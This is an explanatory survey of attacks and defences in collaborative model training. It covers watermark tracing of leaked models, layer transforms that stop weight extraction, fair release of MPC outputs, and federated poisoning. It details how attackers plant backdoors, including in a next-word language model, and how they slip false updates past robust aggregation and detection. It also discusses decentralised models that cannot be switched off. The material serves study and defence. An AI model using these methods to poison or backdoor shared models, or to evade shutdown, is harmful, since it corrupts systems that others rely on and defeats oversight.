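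Across four image datasets, TraMark matched 99.58 per cent of the marked copies to the right client, against 87.50 per cent for FedTracker. Its marked models were on average 0.54 percentage points less accurate than models trained without marks. The verifier picks the client whose digit the suspect model recognises best, so these results don't measure how often it would wrongly attribute a model from elsewhere to a client.

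A leaker can try to remove the mark by fine-tuning, or training the copy further on the leaker's own data. Thirty passes over the data had little effect on TraMark's marks. The leaker can also prune the copy by setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 30 to 70 per cent of the weights left the marks and the accuracy largely intact, but heavier pruning damaged both. Storing the weights with 8 bits each lowered the share of correctly matched copies from 99.17 to 98.34 per cent.

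Xu and colleagues also considered a leaker who knows about the mark and uses a tool for removing backdoors. On pictures of clothing, the share of correct matches fell from 96.67 to 70 per cent, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 91.20 to 73.46 per cent. On small colour photographs in ten categories, the model lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and one copy in ten escaped identification. With a hundred categories, the tool did not remove any marks.

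EmbTracker marks language models, which store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in their vocabulary. The coordinator trains one embedding to trigger a set response and then assigns it to a different word in each client's copy. This changes only 4,096 of the seven billion weights in one version of Llama 2. The clients train small added matrices and don't change the embeddings, so their training doesn't overwrite the mark. On 11 datasets, the triggers produced the set response between 95 and 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy mostly fell by no more than one or two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also report that the marks withstand fine-tuning, pruning and storage at lower precision.

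They assume that leakers work alone and don't know about the marks. The marks may not stay secret if the group started from a public model, because a client could compare the embeddings in its copy with the published ones.

### Leakers who combine their copies

Two leakers can weaken the triggers in their copies of the model by averaging the copies' weights. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 clients whose copies carried ordinary individual triggers. The averaged model remained accurate on its main task but responded far less reliably to either client's triggers. The attack needs no data and very little computation. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) points out that one participant can carry out the attack alone by joining under two names and collecting two differently marked copies.

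Researchers who worked on tracing leaked digital content had already developed codes for this problem. With one family, called Tardos codes, all copies share the same triggers but have different, randomly assigned answers. For each trigger, the coordinator secretly decides how likely each answer is to be assigned. Suppose a suspect model gives an answer that each client had probability $p$ of being assigned. The verifier then changes every client's suspicion score by

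$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ if the client's copy has that answer,} \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ if it does not}$$

For $p = 0.1$, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent client matches one time in ten, so its score changes by $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$ on average. The colluders' scores tend to rise, because the combined model's answers come from their copies. The verifier accuses a client only if its score passes a threshold chosen to keep the risk of a false accusation below a set level.

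This works only if the combined model gives an answer that at least one colluder's copy would have given, but averaged neural networks often give a different one. BlackCATT's coordinator therefore trains the copies so that combining them still produces one of the colluders' answers, and it adjusts the triggers during training. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that the method withstood several colluders, as well as fine-tuning and pruning, on different networks and datasets. Earlier federated work with these codes had covered only a small network for handwritten digits.

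ZK-Trace puts a Tardos code in the weights. Karim and colleagues designed this mark to withstand two colluders. They set the permitted risk of a false accusation at one in a thousand per investigation, assuming that the colluders' choices are independent of the innocent stations' secret codes. In a simulated federation of ten stations, ZK-Trace traced all 160 unmixed copies and 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies without accusing an innocent station.

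A leaker can also use distillation, in which it trains a new model to imitate its copy. Distillation erased every weight-based mark that Karim and colleagues tested. A mark they placed in the model's features, the intermediate values it computes from an input, survived in all 20 runs in which the new model imitated those features, and in 19 of 20 when the new model also had a different architecture. It disappeared when the new model imitated only the outputs. This mark also lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on the navigation data and 6.1 on photographs, which is a large loss for a defence that a leaker can avoid by imitating only the outputs.

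Even a correct match may not identify the culprit, because the coordinator holds every marked copy and could have leaked one itself. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that ZK-Trace can't distinguish a leak by the coordinator from one by a participant. Tracing also can't begin until someone finds a suspect model, so it does little about a hospital that leaves the federation and quietly keeps using its copy on its own patients.

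### Parts that stop fitting together

In open training over the internet, the organisers can give each participant only one block of layers, so that no participant has the whole model to leak. But a participant can repeatedly leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different block until it has collected them all.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose regularly changing all of a model's blocks together so that old blocks become useless. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights, 2 and 3, held by different participants, so that an input of 1 gives 6. The participants agree on a random number, 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and gets 10, the second divides its weight by 5 and gets 0.6, and the model still gives 6. Someone who combines the new first weight with the old second one gets 10 × 3 = 30 instead of 6.

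Anyone who knows the 5 can correct this error, and the participants on either side of a boundary know the latest number. Suppose the next two numbers are 4 and 0.5, so the weights become 40 and 0.15, then 20 and 0.3. A cheat who kept the 10 and later obtained the 0.3 gets 3 instead of 6. To correct this, it must multiply by 4 × 0.5 = 2, but it doesn't know the 4 because it was away when the others used it. The protocol makes newcomers wait two periods before they receive a block, so that no one can collect neighbouring blocks in consecutive periods.

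In a real network, the random number becomes an invertible matrix $T$. If $V$ is the last matrix of one block and $U$ the first matrix of the next, the participants replace $V$ with $VT$ and $U$ with $T^{-1}U$. The model's output stays the same because

$$VT\,T^{-1}U = VU$$

They are then supposed to delete $T$. For a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, $T$ has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million numbers, which is far too many to guess. Long and colleagues mostly use random matrices that rotate or reflect values without stretching them, which keeps rounding errors small. After 10,000 such transforms, two small language models predicted text almost as well as before. At lower precision, maintaining this performance required keeping a more exact copy of the weights on disk.

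With a transform every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3 per cent longer to answer and used about 10 per cent more memory on the graphics processor. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to the memory. GPT-2-type models reached almost the same final error with and without the transforms. These runs used Muon as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The method doesn't work directly with the widely used optimiser Adam, because Adam stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to adapt them to the transformed weights.

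### Attempts to extract the model

Long and colleagues tested a thief who had collected every layer of the Llama model, but with mismatched transforms at the boundaries. The assembled model was about as bad as one with random weights. The thief then fine-tuned it, and the researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80 per cent. If the original training cost \$10 million, the thief would have to spend \$6 million to \$8 million. These figures apply to ordinary fine-tuning with many mismatched boundaries. A better method, or a set of layers that already partly fit, could make the theft cheaper.

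One such method would need almost no computation. In the example with two weights, an input of 1 leaves the first block as 10 in one period and as 20 two periods later. Comparing the two values reveals the missing factor of 2. With matrices, a thief needs enough matching values from both periods to solve for the missing transform. Long and colleagues argue that the same inputs are very unlikely to reach the thief twice by chance. A thief could force a match by sending the same false values from an earlier block both times. Long and colleagues expect comparisons with other copies of that block to expose this, but they did not measure how often the comparisons would succeed. Once the model is in public use, a dishonest participant can also repeat an input by acting as a customer and asking the same question twice.

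A thief can also try to collect blocks that still fit. Suppose the model has $S$ blocks, the network keeps $R$ copies of each, and the thief controls a fraction $p$ of the machines. Long and colleagues calculate that it needs all the blocks from within three consecutive periods, and that its chance of success over $T$ periods is roughly

$$T\,(3pR)^S$$

as long as this number is small. With ten blocks, ten copies of each and a thief who controls one machine in a thousand, the chance over a million periods is about one in two billion. At 30 seconds per period, that is nearly a year. Without the transforms, the same thief would almost certainly have every block within 1,000 periods, or about eight hours. But if it controls one machine in a hundred, the full version of the formula gives it a 76 per cent chance over the million periods, even with the transforms. The calculation assumes that the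 network reassigns machines at random in every period. Long and colleagues would make collecting harder by keeping machines on the same block and giving free places to those that have waited longest.

Transforms don't help if one party holds a copy of every block in the same period, because those blocks fit together. A rule that keeps all of a participant's machines on one block would prevent this, but a party with many machines can get around it by registering them under separate identities, known as Sybil identities. Each identity still needs a real machine that can run a block. With ten copies of each of ten blocks, a party with a tenth of the machines would get the complete model in about 1.4 per cent of random assignments.

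Long and colleagues therefore assume that most participants are honest and that no group of cheats controls more than a small fraction of the machines. This is plausible for a very large public run but not for ten hospitals, where three colluding members would control 30 per cent. The protocol also needs secure connections and a way to check that participants do their work. All the experiments ran on a single machine and did not test whether information might leak through timing.

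### A model that nobody can switch off

The reason for preventing extraction is commercial. Long, who also led the later paper, proposed in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that contributors be rewarded with a share in the model they train. If anyone could take the complete weights, they could run the model more cheaply in one data centre, and the shares would lose their value.

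Long also raised the main objection to his own proposal. A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough participants remain to hold all its parts. To stop it, nearly all of them would have to withdraw within a short time, and they would lose income by doing so. A profitable model would also keep attracting new participants. Long considered the difficulty of stopping such a model the most serious long-term risk of this kind of training.

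Long suggested one emergency measure for stopping a dangerous training run. If the network relies on random audits and deposits, outsiders could ruin the run by repeatedly joining and sending bad updates, though this would be very expensive. Nearly perfect checks that take little compute would protect honest participants from sabotage, but they would also make this measure impossible. Long thought that physically disrupting the communication network might then be the only option left. Bad updates also wouldn't affect a finished model that only answers questions.

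Long nevertheless argued that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The data and methods would be public, more people would share control, and companies would have less reason to race each other. Nobody could secretly retrain the model for harmful purposes, because nobody could take the weights. An openly released model can be secretly retrained, and nobody can shut it down because the copies cannot be recalled.

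But outsiders can examine the weights of an openly released model. Long and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants with different interests jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules for its use and publish measurements that outsiders can check. Monitoring might reveal that a model had become dangerous, but shutting it down would still require enough participants to give up their income.

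## Taking the output of a secure computation and leaving the others with nothing

When parties train a model under secure multi-party computation (MPC), none of them has a copy to leak during training, because the weights exist only as secret shares. The parties combine the shares in a last step, when a dishonest party can take the finished model and leave the others with nothing. Federated learning is less exposed to this, because clients still have the previous round's model if someone withholds the final one.

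Suppose two hospitals have trained a model this way, and one of its weights is 1.00, stored as the whole number 100. Hospital A holds the share 640 and hospital B holds 469. The shares add up to 1,109, which leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 1,009. If B sends its share first, A can work out the weight and then stop answering. B still has only 469, so it can't tell which of 1,009 numbers the weight is. Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help, because A can wait for B's message before deciding whether to send its own. A can also send a false share. A protocol built for malicious participants lets B detect this, but B still doesn't have the true share.

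Hospitals can also hire servers to do the training. In *BLAZE*, Patra and Suresh (2020) consider a paid service run by three servers, one of which may be malicious. In a simplified version of their scheme, the servers split a model weight of 100 into the numbers 401, 733 and 225, so that 225 − 401 − 733 leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 1009. Server A holds 401 and 733, server B holds 401 and 225, and server C holds 733 and 225. No server can work out the weight alone, but any two can.

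At the end, each of ten hospitals receives every number from one server and a hash of it, a short fingerprint, from the other server that holds it. If the two don't match, the hospital stops. Suppose server C is corrupt and works with one of the hospitals. It sends that hospital the true 733 and sends the other nine a false number. The nine see that C's number doesn't match A's hash, but they can't tell which server lied, so they stop, and only C's accomplice gets the model. Patra and Suresh point out that this would strongly discourage honest parties from using the service again.

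### Four guarantees

*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) defines four levels of protection that cryptographers distinguish. Under security with abort, a cheat learns nothing beyond the output, but it can take the output and keep it from everyone else. This guarantee rules out spying on the hospitals' records but permits the theft by C and its accomplice. Identifiable abort also permits the theft, but all honest parties learn the identity of at least one cheat. The nine hospitals would know that C had lied and could refuse to pay it.

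Output fairness means a cheating party can stop the computation only before learning anything from it. C could still ruin the training run, but then its accomplice wouldn't get the model either. Guaranteed output delivery, also called robustness or full security, means the honest parties get the output whatever the cheating parties do.

Under a fair protocol, a cheating participant that wants the model has a reason not to abort, because aborting wastes its own effort. A competitor or saboteur might still want to ruin the run. Suresh (2021), in *MPCLeague*, argues that commercial services need guaranteed output, because under fairness alone one malicious server can keep aborting until customers leave.

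### Why somebody is always ahead

The party that sends the last message of a protocol has already received everything it will get, so it loses nothing by withholding that message. If the receiver doesn't need the message, the parties can drop it, and the same reasoning applies to the message before. They can't drop every message, so at some point one party must know more than the other.

Cleve made this idea precise in 1986 by studying how two parties can toss a coin by exchanging messages. At every moment, each party has a fallback, the result it would announce if the other went silent. Before the first message the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree half the time. After the last of $r$ rounds they always agree. With two messages per round, the probability of agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 over $2r$ messages, so at least one message must raise it by

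$$\frac{1/2}{2r} = \frac{1}{4r}$$

or more. The party that receives this message now has a better idea of the other's fallback than it had before. If it wants heads, it can quit when its own new fallback is heads, because the other party's fallback is then more likely to be heads too. Otherwise it carries on.

Cohen and colleagues use a version of this attack in which the cheat either quits in one fixed round or never quits. If the two parties always agree when both are honest, some cheat can shift the other's result by at least $1/(16r+4)$. For 100 rounds, that is about 0.06 percentage points. More rounds lower this minimum, but reducing it to one in a billion takes more than 60 million rounds, and cryptographers usually demand far smaller errors.

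A fair protocol would prevent such a shift. A party could quit only before it learned anything about the coin, and the other could then toss its own unbiased coin. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out a general method for making every two-party computation fair. The theorem applies to training too, because if two hospitals could fairly compute both a model and a random number, they could use the number's first bit as a coin toss. It also extends to larger groups in which half or more of the members may cheat, because five colluding hospitals out of ten can act as one party against the other five.

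Some simple computations are exceptions. Suppose two hospitals want to know whether at least one of them has seen a certain side effect, and hospital A gets the answer first. If A quits, B assumes that A's input was "no" and uses its own input as the answer. If A really entered "no", B's answer is correct. If A entered "yes", the joint answer had to be "yes", so A learned nothing about B from it. Either way, A gains no unfair advantage. Cohen and colleagues cite a protocol by Gordon and Katz that answers this question for any number of parties, and reduce the number of rounds it needs. Comparing two numbers from a small range is another exception.

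If party A quits with the joint model before party B receives it, B can still use a model trained only on its own records, but B joined the group to improve on that weak model.

### What an honest majority restores

Fairness becomes possible again if more than half of the parties are honest. Suppose at most four of ten hospitals cheat. The protocol gives each hospital one share of the finished model, in a form that lets the hospitals correct false shares. Any five shares reveal the model, so the cheats have too few. If they disrupt the protocol before the shares go out, they learn nothing. If they wait until afterwards, the honest hospitals, of which there are at least six, already have enough shares to recover the model.

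No such threshold works if five of the ten hospitals cheat. If five shares are enough to open the model, the cheats can open it by themselves and stop the protocol before the others receive their shares. If it takes six or more, the five honest hospitals can't open the model without a cheat's help.

The honest hospitals can get from fairness to guaranteed output by using a protocol that identifies a cheat whenever somebody aborts. They expel that cheat and start again, so with four cheats they need at most five attempts. But a cheat that waits until the end of a run can waste all of that run's training, so in the worst case the hospitals have to do the training five times.

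Cohen and colleagues showed how to limit the restarts in large groups. The group randomly elects a committee to do the computation, so only committee members can abort it. Their error formula gives a probability of at most about one in 80,000 that a committee of 500 lacks an honest majority when 30 per cent of 10,000 participants cheat. The result assumes that the cheaters are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover someone who bribes members after the election. The method also needs protection against Sybil identities, since a party that registers thousands of false participants could fill the committee. Even then, training a neural network under MPC among 500 parties would probably be far too slow.

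### Three or four servers, one of them malicious

If one of two hospitals cheats, the other is not a majority, so Suresh's two-party system assumes that both follow the protocol. The hospitals can instead add a neutral server, which holds shares of the data but not the records themselves. BLAZE's three-server design tolerates one malicious server.

BLAZE achieves fairness by making the servers commit to their numbers, as if in sealed envelopes, before anyone reveals them. In the example, A and C each send B a commitment to 733, the number B lacks. If the two commitments differ, one of the servers is cheating, and the protocol stops before anyone learns the weight. The servers do the same for 401 and 225. Once all the commitments match, C can no longer replace 733 or keep it from B, because A can open the same envelope. One server could still tell another to continue and the third to stop.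 BLAZE prevents this with secret codes, exchanged in advance, that prove who sent the stop signal.

To receive the model, each hospital gets the commitments from all three servers, keeps the version that the majority sent, and then accepts only numbers that match it. Patra and Suresh allow the malicious server to collude with any number of hospitals, so the design needs an honest majority among the servers but not among the hospitals. If two servers collude, they can read the hospitals' records as well as the model.

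In the fair last step, the servers exchange four rounds of messages instead of one and send 384 bits per weight instead of 192. For a model with 784 weights, that is about 38 kilobytes instead of 19. The servers run this step only once, after training.

Patra and Suresh measured training for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks. Their servers were in Australia, South Asia and South-East Asia. For logistic regression with 784 input features and 128 examples per step, BLAZE could prepare 244 steps a minute and carry out 1,945 a minute once the data were available. ABY3, an earlier system that offers only security with abort, reached about 61 steps a minute in each phase in Patra and Suresh's own implementation. BLAZE is faster because it multiplies shared numbers more efficiently, so the comparison shows that a fair system can be fast but not how much fairness slows training.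 The appendix gives much lower speeds for similar model sizes, about 31 and 61 steps a minute, which Patra and Suresh link to the protocol's delay. Preparing and running 1,000 steps would take about 5 minutes at the higher speeds and 48 at the lower ones.

*Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2021) uses four servers, one of which may be malicious. It splits every number into pieces so that each server lacks one piece, which the other three all hold. Before the last step, the servers send each other word of whether their checks succeeded and follow the majority. They then exchange the missing pieces, and each server accepts the version that most of the others sent. This makes the output fair without commitments. The fourth server makes the protocol simpler and faster, but the protocol can still withstand only one malicious server.

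Other versions of Tetrad guarantee the output. If two messages conflict, the servers use the conflict to find one server that must be honest, and it finishes the computation alone. SWIFT, the three-server system in Suresh's thesis, also guarantees the output against one malicious server. But the chosen server can see data that the shares were meant to hide. Suresh notes that Fantastic Four, which describes a rival four-server system, claims a better form of robustness called private robustness, but that the SWIFT paper showed the two security models to be theoretically equivalent. The equivalence may not satisfy a hospital that must keep data confidential even from honest outsiders.

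Koti and colleagues measured one training step on 128 images, with servers spread across Australia, Asia and Europe. The table shows the versions they designed for low cost.

| Network | Weights | Fair output | Guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 118,000 | 5.3 seconds, \$0.03 | 6.3 seconds, \$0.04 |
| LeNet | 431,000 | 17.9 seconds, \$0.24 | 18.9 seconds, \$0.26 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 194.6 seconds, \$4.00 | 195.6 seconds, \$4.47 |

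Guaranteeing the output added about a second per step for all three networks and raised the cost by 9 to 12 per cent. Most of the expense comes from using MPC to train the networks. For VGG16, one pass through a standard set of 50,000 small photographs takes 391 steps. At these rates, a pass would take about 21 hours and cost about \$1,560 with fair output or \$1,750 with guaranteed output. A hundred passes would take nearly three months.

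### Releasing the model in blocks

Parties without an honest majority can't guarantee fairness for every computation, but they can limit how far ahead a quitter gets. Suppose two companies hold shares of a model with 7 billion weights and divide it into 1,000 equal blocks. They exchange the shares of one block and check them against earlier commitments before going on to the next. A company that quits is then at most one block, or 7 million weights, ahead of the other.

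Smaller blocks reduce this lead but take longer. A round trip between Patra and Suresh's servers in Australia and South Asia took about 0.15 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 exchanges add about two and a half minutes. Cutting the lead to 7,000 weights would take a million exchanges, or about 42 hours.

The value of the lead depends on how well an incomplete model works. If one company quits after receiving the last block, it has the whole model and the other lacks 0.1 per cent of the weights. If the blocks follow the order of the layers, the missing weights could all lie in the last layer, where a gap might spoil many answers. The companies can avoid this by assigning weights to blocks at random, so that about one weight in a thousand is missing from each layer. If the company without the last block replaces the missing weights with zeros, and the missing terms are roughly independent, the sums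 computed in each layer will be off by about $\sqrt{0.001}$, or 3 per cent, of their usual size.

The model would probably still be usable, since Xu and colleagues pruned image models far more heavily and they remained largely accurate. However, pruning removes only the smallest weights, while a random block also contains large ones. If a few weights matter far more than the rest, the last block might contain one of them. The party missing that block could then try to make up for the missing weights by training the model a little further.

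A company may not need to wait for the last block before quitting, since a model with 99 per cent of its weights could already be useful. This does little harm to the other company, which has almost all of the same weights. But if one company has much more data and computing power, it can quit halfway and train the missing parts, leaving the other with half a model it can't repair.

The same imbalance affects a related scheme in which both companies hold the model in encrypted form and release the key bit by bit. A company that quits early is at most one bit ahead, so it has at best half as many keys left to try as the other. Suppose the quitter can try a billion keys a second and the other company a million. If the quitter lacks 49 bits and the other company lacks 50, the quitter can try all its remaining keys in about six and a half days, while the other company would need almost 36 years.

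### Deposits for quitters

A deposit can make quitting unprofitable. Before the last step, each party pays money into a contract on a public ledger, a shared record that no single party can alter. The contract returns the deposit if the party reveals its share before a deadline, and otherwise divides it among the others. Anyone can check a revealed share against an earlier commitment. The parties shouldn't publish shares of the model itself, because anyone reading the ledger could assemble it. They can instead exchange the encrypted model privately and publish only shares of the key, which are much smaller.

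The deposit needed to deter free riding depended on the chance that an audit would catch the fraud. Here a missing share is visible to everyone, so detection is certain. Let $V_1$ be the model's value to a party that has it alone and $V_2$ its value if everyone has it. Quitting loses money if the deposit $D$ satisfies

$$D > V_1 - V_2$$

If a model is worth \$5 million to a company that has it alone and \$3 million if the others have it too, the company's deposit must exceed \$2 million. Business rivals need larger deposits than hospitals that serve different cities, because rivals gain more from having the model to themselves. If several parties collude, only one of them has to quit, so each deposit must exceed their combined gain.

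A deposit large enough to deter quitting may still be too small to compensate the victims. If nine companies each lose a model worth \$3 million to them, full compensation would cost \$27 million. Deposits of that size would exclude many small participants. A party also loses its deposit if it misses the deadline because its connection fails. A longer deadline reduces this risk but ties up everyone's money for longer.

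### Releasing to everyone or to no one

The parties could also give their shares to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to hide them even from the machine's owner. The program in the TEE would assemble the model and send it to everybody. But the owner controls the machine's network connection, so it could let its own copy through and block everyone else's. A public ledger can't replace the TEE, because anyone could read the model from it.

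Combining trusted execution environments (TEEs) with a ledger can prevent one party from taking the model and leaving the others with nothing. Each party has a TEE containing the encrypted model and the key. The TEE decrypts the model only when it sees proof that a release message, approved by all parties, has appeared on the ledger. A cheating party can withhold its approval, but then nobody gets the model. If it posts the message to unlock its own copy, the other parties can use the same proof to unlock theirs. This doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because the TEEs and the ledger together act as a trusted party. The ledger has to remain accessible to everyone, and a participant that can break into its own TEE can take the model without posting anything.

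## How false updates distort a shared model

In federated learning, one participant can cancel a round's change to a weight by sending one false number. In the example round, the ten hospitals raise one weight by 1.00 on average. If one of the two hospitals that would have sent 1.00 sends −9 instead, the total drops from 10 to 0, and the weight doesn't change even though the other nine hospitals trained for the whole round. If it sends −19, the weight moves by 1.00 in the wrong direction.

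### False records and false updates

A hospital that sends −9 has skipped the prescribed training and made up its update, which researchers call model poisoning. In data poisoning, the hospital falsifies its records, for example by labeling scans that show pneumonia as healthy, and then trains on them as prescribed. A zero-knowledge proof of training would expose the made-up update but not the falsified records.

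Data poisoning requires only access to the records, so more people can do it, but it gives them less control. Relabelled scans are unlikely to produce a −9 in a round where ordinary training produces about 1. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites several studies in which data poisoning did little to lower a shared model's overall accuracy.

Attackers can use either method for different purposes. A competitor might want the model to fail at everything. Another attacker might want it to misread one kind of scan, such as scans of a rare tumour, but otherwise work well. With a backdoor, the errors appear only on inputs the attacker chooses, such as scans with a small bright square in one corner.

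In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) considered general damage the less interesting aim because the attacker gains nothing from a useless model and the coordinator can see that something is wrong. Mouri and colleagues consider it the more serious threat because it can ruin the model entirely. A coordinator with a good test set will notice general damage and can return to an earlier version of the model, but the test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain scans with bright squares.

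### Replacing the whole model

Averaging shrinks each participant's contribution, but a participant that knows by how much can make up for it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this to install a model of the attacker's choice in a single round. The attacker starts from the current model and trains a version $x$ that does the main task well but also contains a backdoor. If $K$ participants count equally and the current weights are $w_t$, the average will be exactly $x$ if the attacker $a$ sends

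$$\Delta_a = K(x - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \;\approx\; K(x - w_t)$$

The attacker can't see the other participants' updates $\Delta_k$, so it leaves them out and assumes their sum is close to zero. This assumption roughly holds near the end of training, when the model has already learned what the participants' data have in common. The remaining updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each participant's data, so they tend to cancel out.

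Suppose that late in training the nine honest hospitals' updates to a weight have the same spread as before but now lie between −0.08 and 0.08 and add up to zero. The tenth hospital is cheating and wants to move the weight by 0.5, so it sends 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the average is 0.5. In the earlier round, the other nine updates added up to 9, so sending 5 would have given an average of 1.4.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, 100 participants trained a model to recognise small colour photographs, and the coordinator picked ten of them per round. The attackers wanted the model to mistake cars for birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Once the model is in use, these backdoors work on unaltered photographs. In the other task, 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of them per round, trained a model to predict the next word, and the attackers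 wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a word of their choice.

A single false update in one round immediately made the model give the attacker's answer on almost all of the chosen inputs, without reducing its accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning in a single round failed to plant the backdoor. When attackers could take part repeatedly, those who controlled 1 per cent of the participants in the photograph task did as well as data poisoners who controlled 20 per cent.

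In the word task, model replacement reached a success rate of 50 per cent with 0.01 per cent of participants, or about eight people. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many to do the same. The paper's introduction puts the number at 400 out of 80,000, or 0.5 per cent, but its results section puts it at 2.5 per cent.

The conditions for the photograph task favoured the attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attackers all the pictures with the chosen feature. They measured success on altered versions of only three pictures that the attackers had not used in training. They note that the model forgets a backdoor faster if honest participants have similar pictures.

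Model replacement also produces conspicuous updates. In both tasks, the attacker had to multiply its update by 100, which a coordinator could easily notice unless secure aggregation hid individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows how the coordinator measures unusual updates can train its model to score as normal. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless describes model replacement as less realistic than planting a backdoor gradually over several rounds.

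### Small shifts in the same direction

A coordinator can guard against outliers like −9 by discarding them or by taking the median, the middle value, instead of the average. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* gets past these defenses by making changes no larger than the natural differences between honest updates. The malicious participants all send the same values, with every weight shifted $z$ standard deviations from the honest mean.

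To choose $z$, the attackers work out how far they can move and still control the median. Suppose $m$ of $n$ participants are malicious. They need a majority, so they are short by

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest participants. They don't have to recruit these participants. It is enough if about $s$ honest values happen to lie even further out than their own, because the false value is then in the middle. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share $\Phi(z)$ of them lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The attackers therefore take the largest $z$ that satisfies

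$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 participants are malicious. A majority is 26, so $s$ is 2, the right-hand side is 0.96, and $z$ is 1.75. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, uses a version of the rule that counts the $s$ values as a share of the honest participants only. This gives 24/26, or about 0.92, and a more cautious $z$ of about 1.4. This version seems more accurate, since the malicious participants' values don't follow the honest distribution.

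In the hospital example, the standard deviation is about 0.05. With four cheats among the ten hospitals, Baruch and colleagues' rule gives $z = 0.84$, so the cheats can shift the weight by about 0.04. If the hospitals that would have sent 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 all send 0.96, the median becomes 0.96, while the average falls only to 0.984. The false values don't stand out because two honest hospitals sent even lower numbers.

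A shift of this size does a lot of harm if it affects every weight in every round. When Baruch and colleagues had all participants shift their values by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on handwritten digits and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on small colour photographs. They attribute the larger drop on photographs to the harder task, on which honest participants disagree more, so attackers can shift the values further.

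They then made a fifth of the participants malicious on the photograph task, again with shifts of one standard deviation. With plain averaging, the model lost 28 per cent of its original accuracy. Three rules designed to resist malicious participants did worse. Trimmed mean, which averages only values near the median, lost 45 per cent, and Krum, which adopts one update that lies close to many others, lost 66 per cent. Bulyan, which combines the two, lost 52 per cent. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift with the honest majority's values, but it offers no protection against a participant that sends an extreme value such as −9.

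Attackers can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor. In one test, 12 of 51 participants taught the model to answer "0" whenever a picture had a bright square in its corner, while aiming to keep each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. Against the three robust rules, the backdoor worked almost every time on handwritten digits and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On photographs, it worked 81 to 95 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Plain averaging reduced the backdoor's success rate to 37 per cent on digits and 7 per cent on photographs, but a larger shift raised the rate on digits to 100 per cent.

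The attackers need to know the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, but not which rule the coordinator uses. Baruch and colleagues estimated both figures from updates that the malicious participants computed honestly on their own data. This works if the participants' data come from the same distribution and the attackers control a representative group. If four children's hospitals were cheating, for example, they would get a poor estimate of the updates from six hospitals for adults.

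### As far as the honest updates are from each other

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, set the limit differently. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way at all.) Their Min-Max attack looks at the distance between whole updates and not at one weight at a time. The attackers start from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$, choose a harmful direction $p$, and send $\bar\Delta + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies

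$$\max_i \lVert \bar\Delta + \gamma p - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

The false update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

For a single weight, this allows a cheat only a small change. The hospitals' numbers are at most 1.08 − 0.92 = 0.16 apart, so a cheat that would have sent 1.00 can go down to 0.92, and the average becomes 0.992. With millions of weights, the attackers gain an advantage from geometry. Suppose each honest update lies at distance $r$ from the average, and the deviations from it are nearly at right angles to one another, as random directions in many dimensions tend to be. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. A false update at distance $\gamma$ from the average, at right angles to all of these deviations, is $\sqrt{\gamma^2 + r^2}$ from each honest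 one, so $\gamma$ can be as large as $r$.

A false update looks no more unusual than an honest one if both deviate from the average honest update by the same distance $r$, but all the attackers can deviate in the same direction. If 20 of 100 clients do so, they shift the average by $0.2r$. The deviations of the 80 honest clients largely cancel, shifting it by only about $0.09r$ in a direction that varies from round to round.

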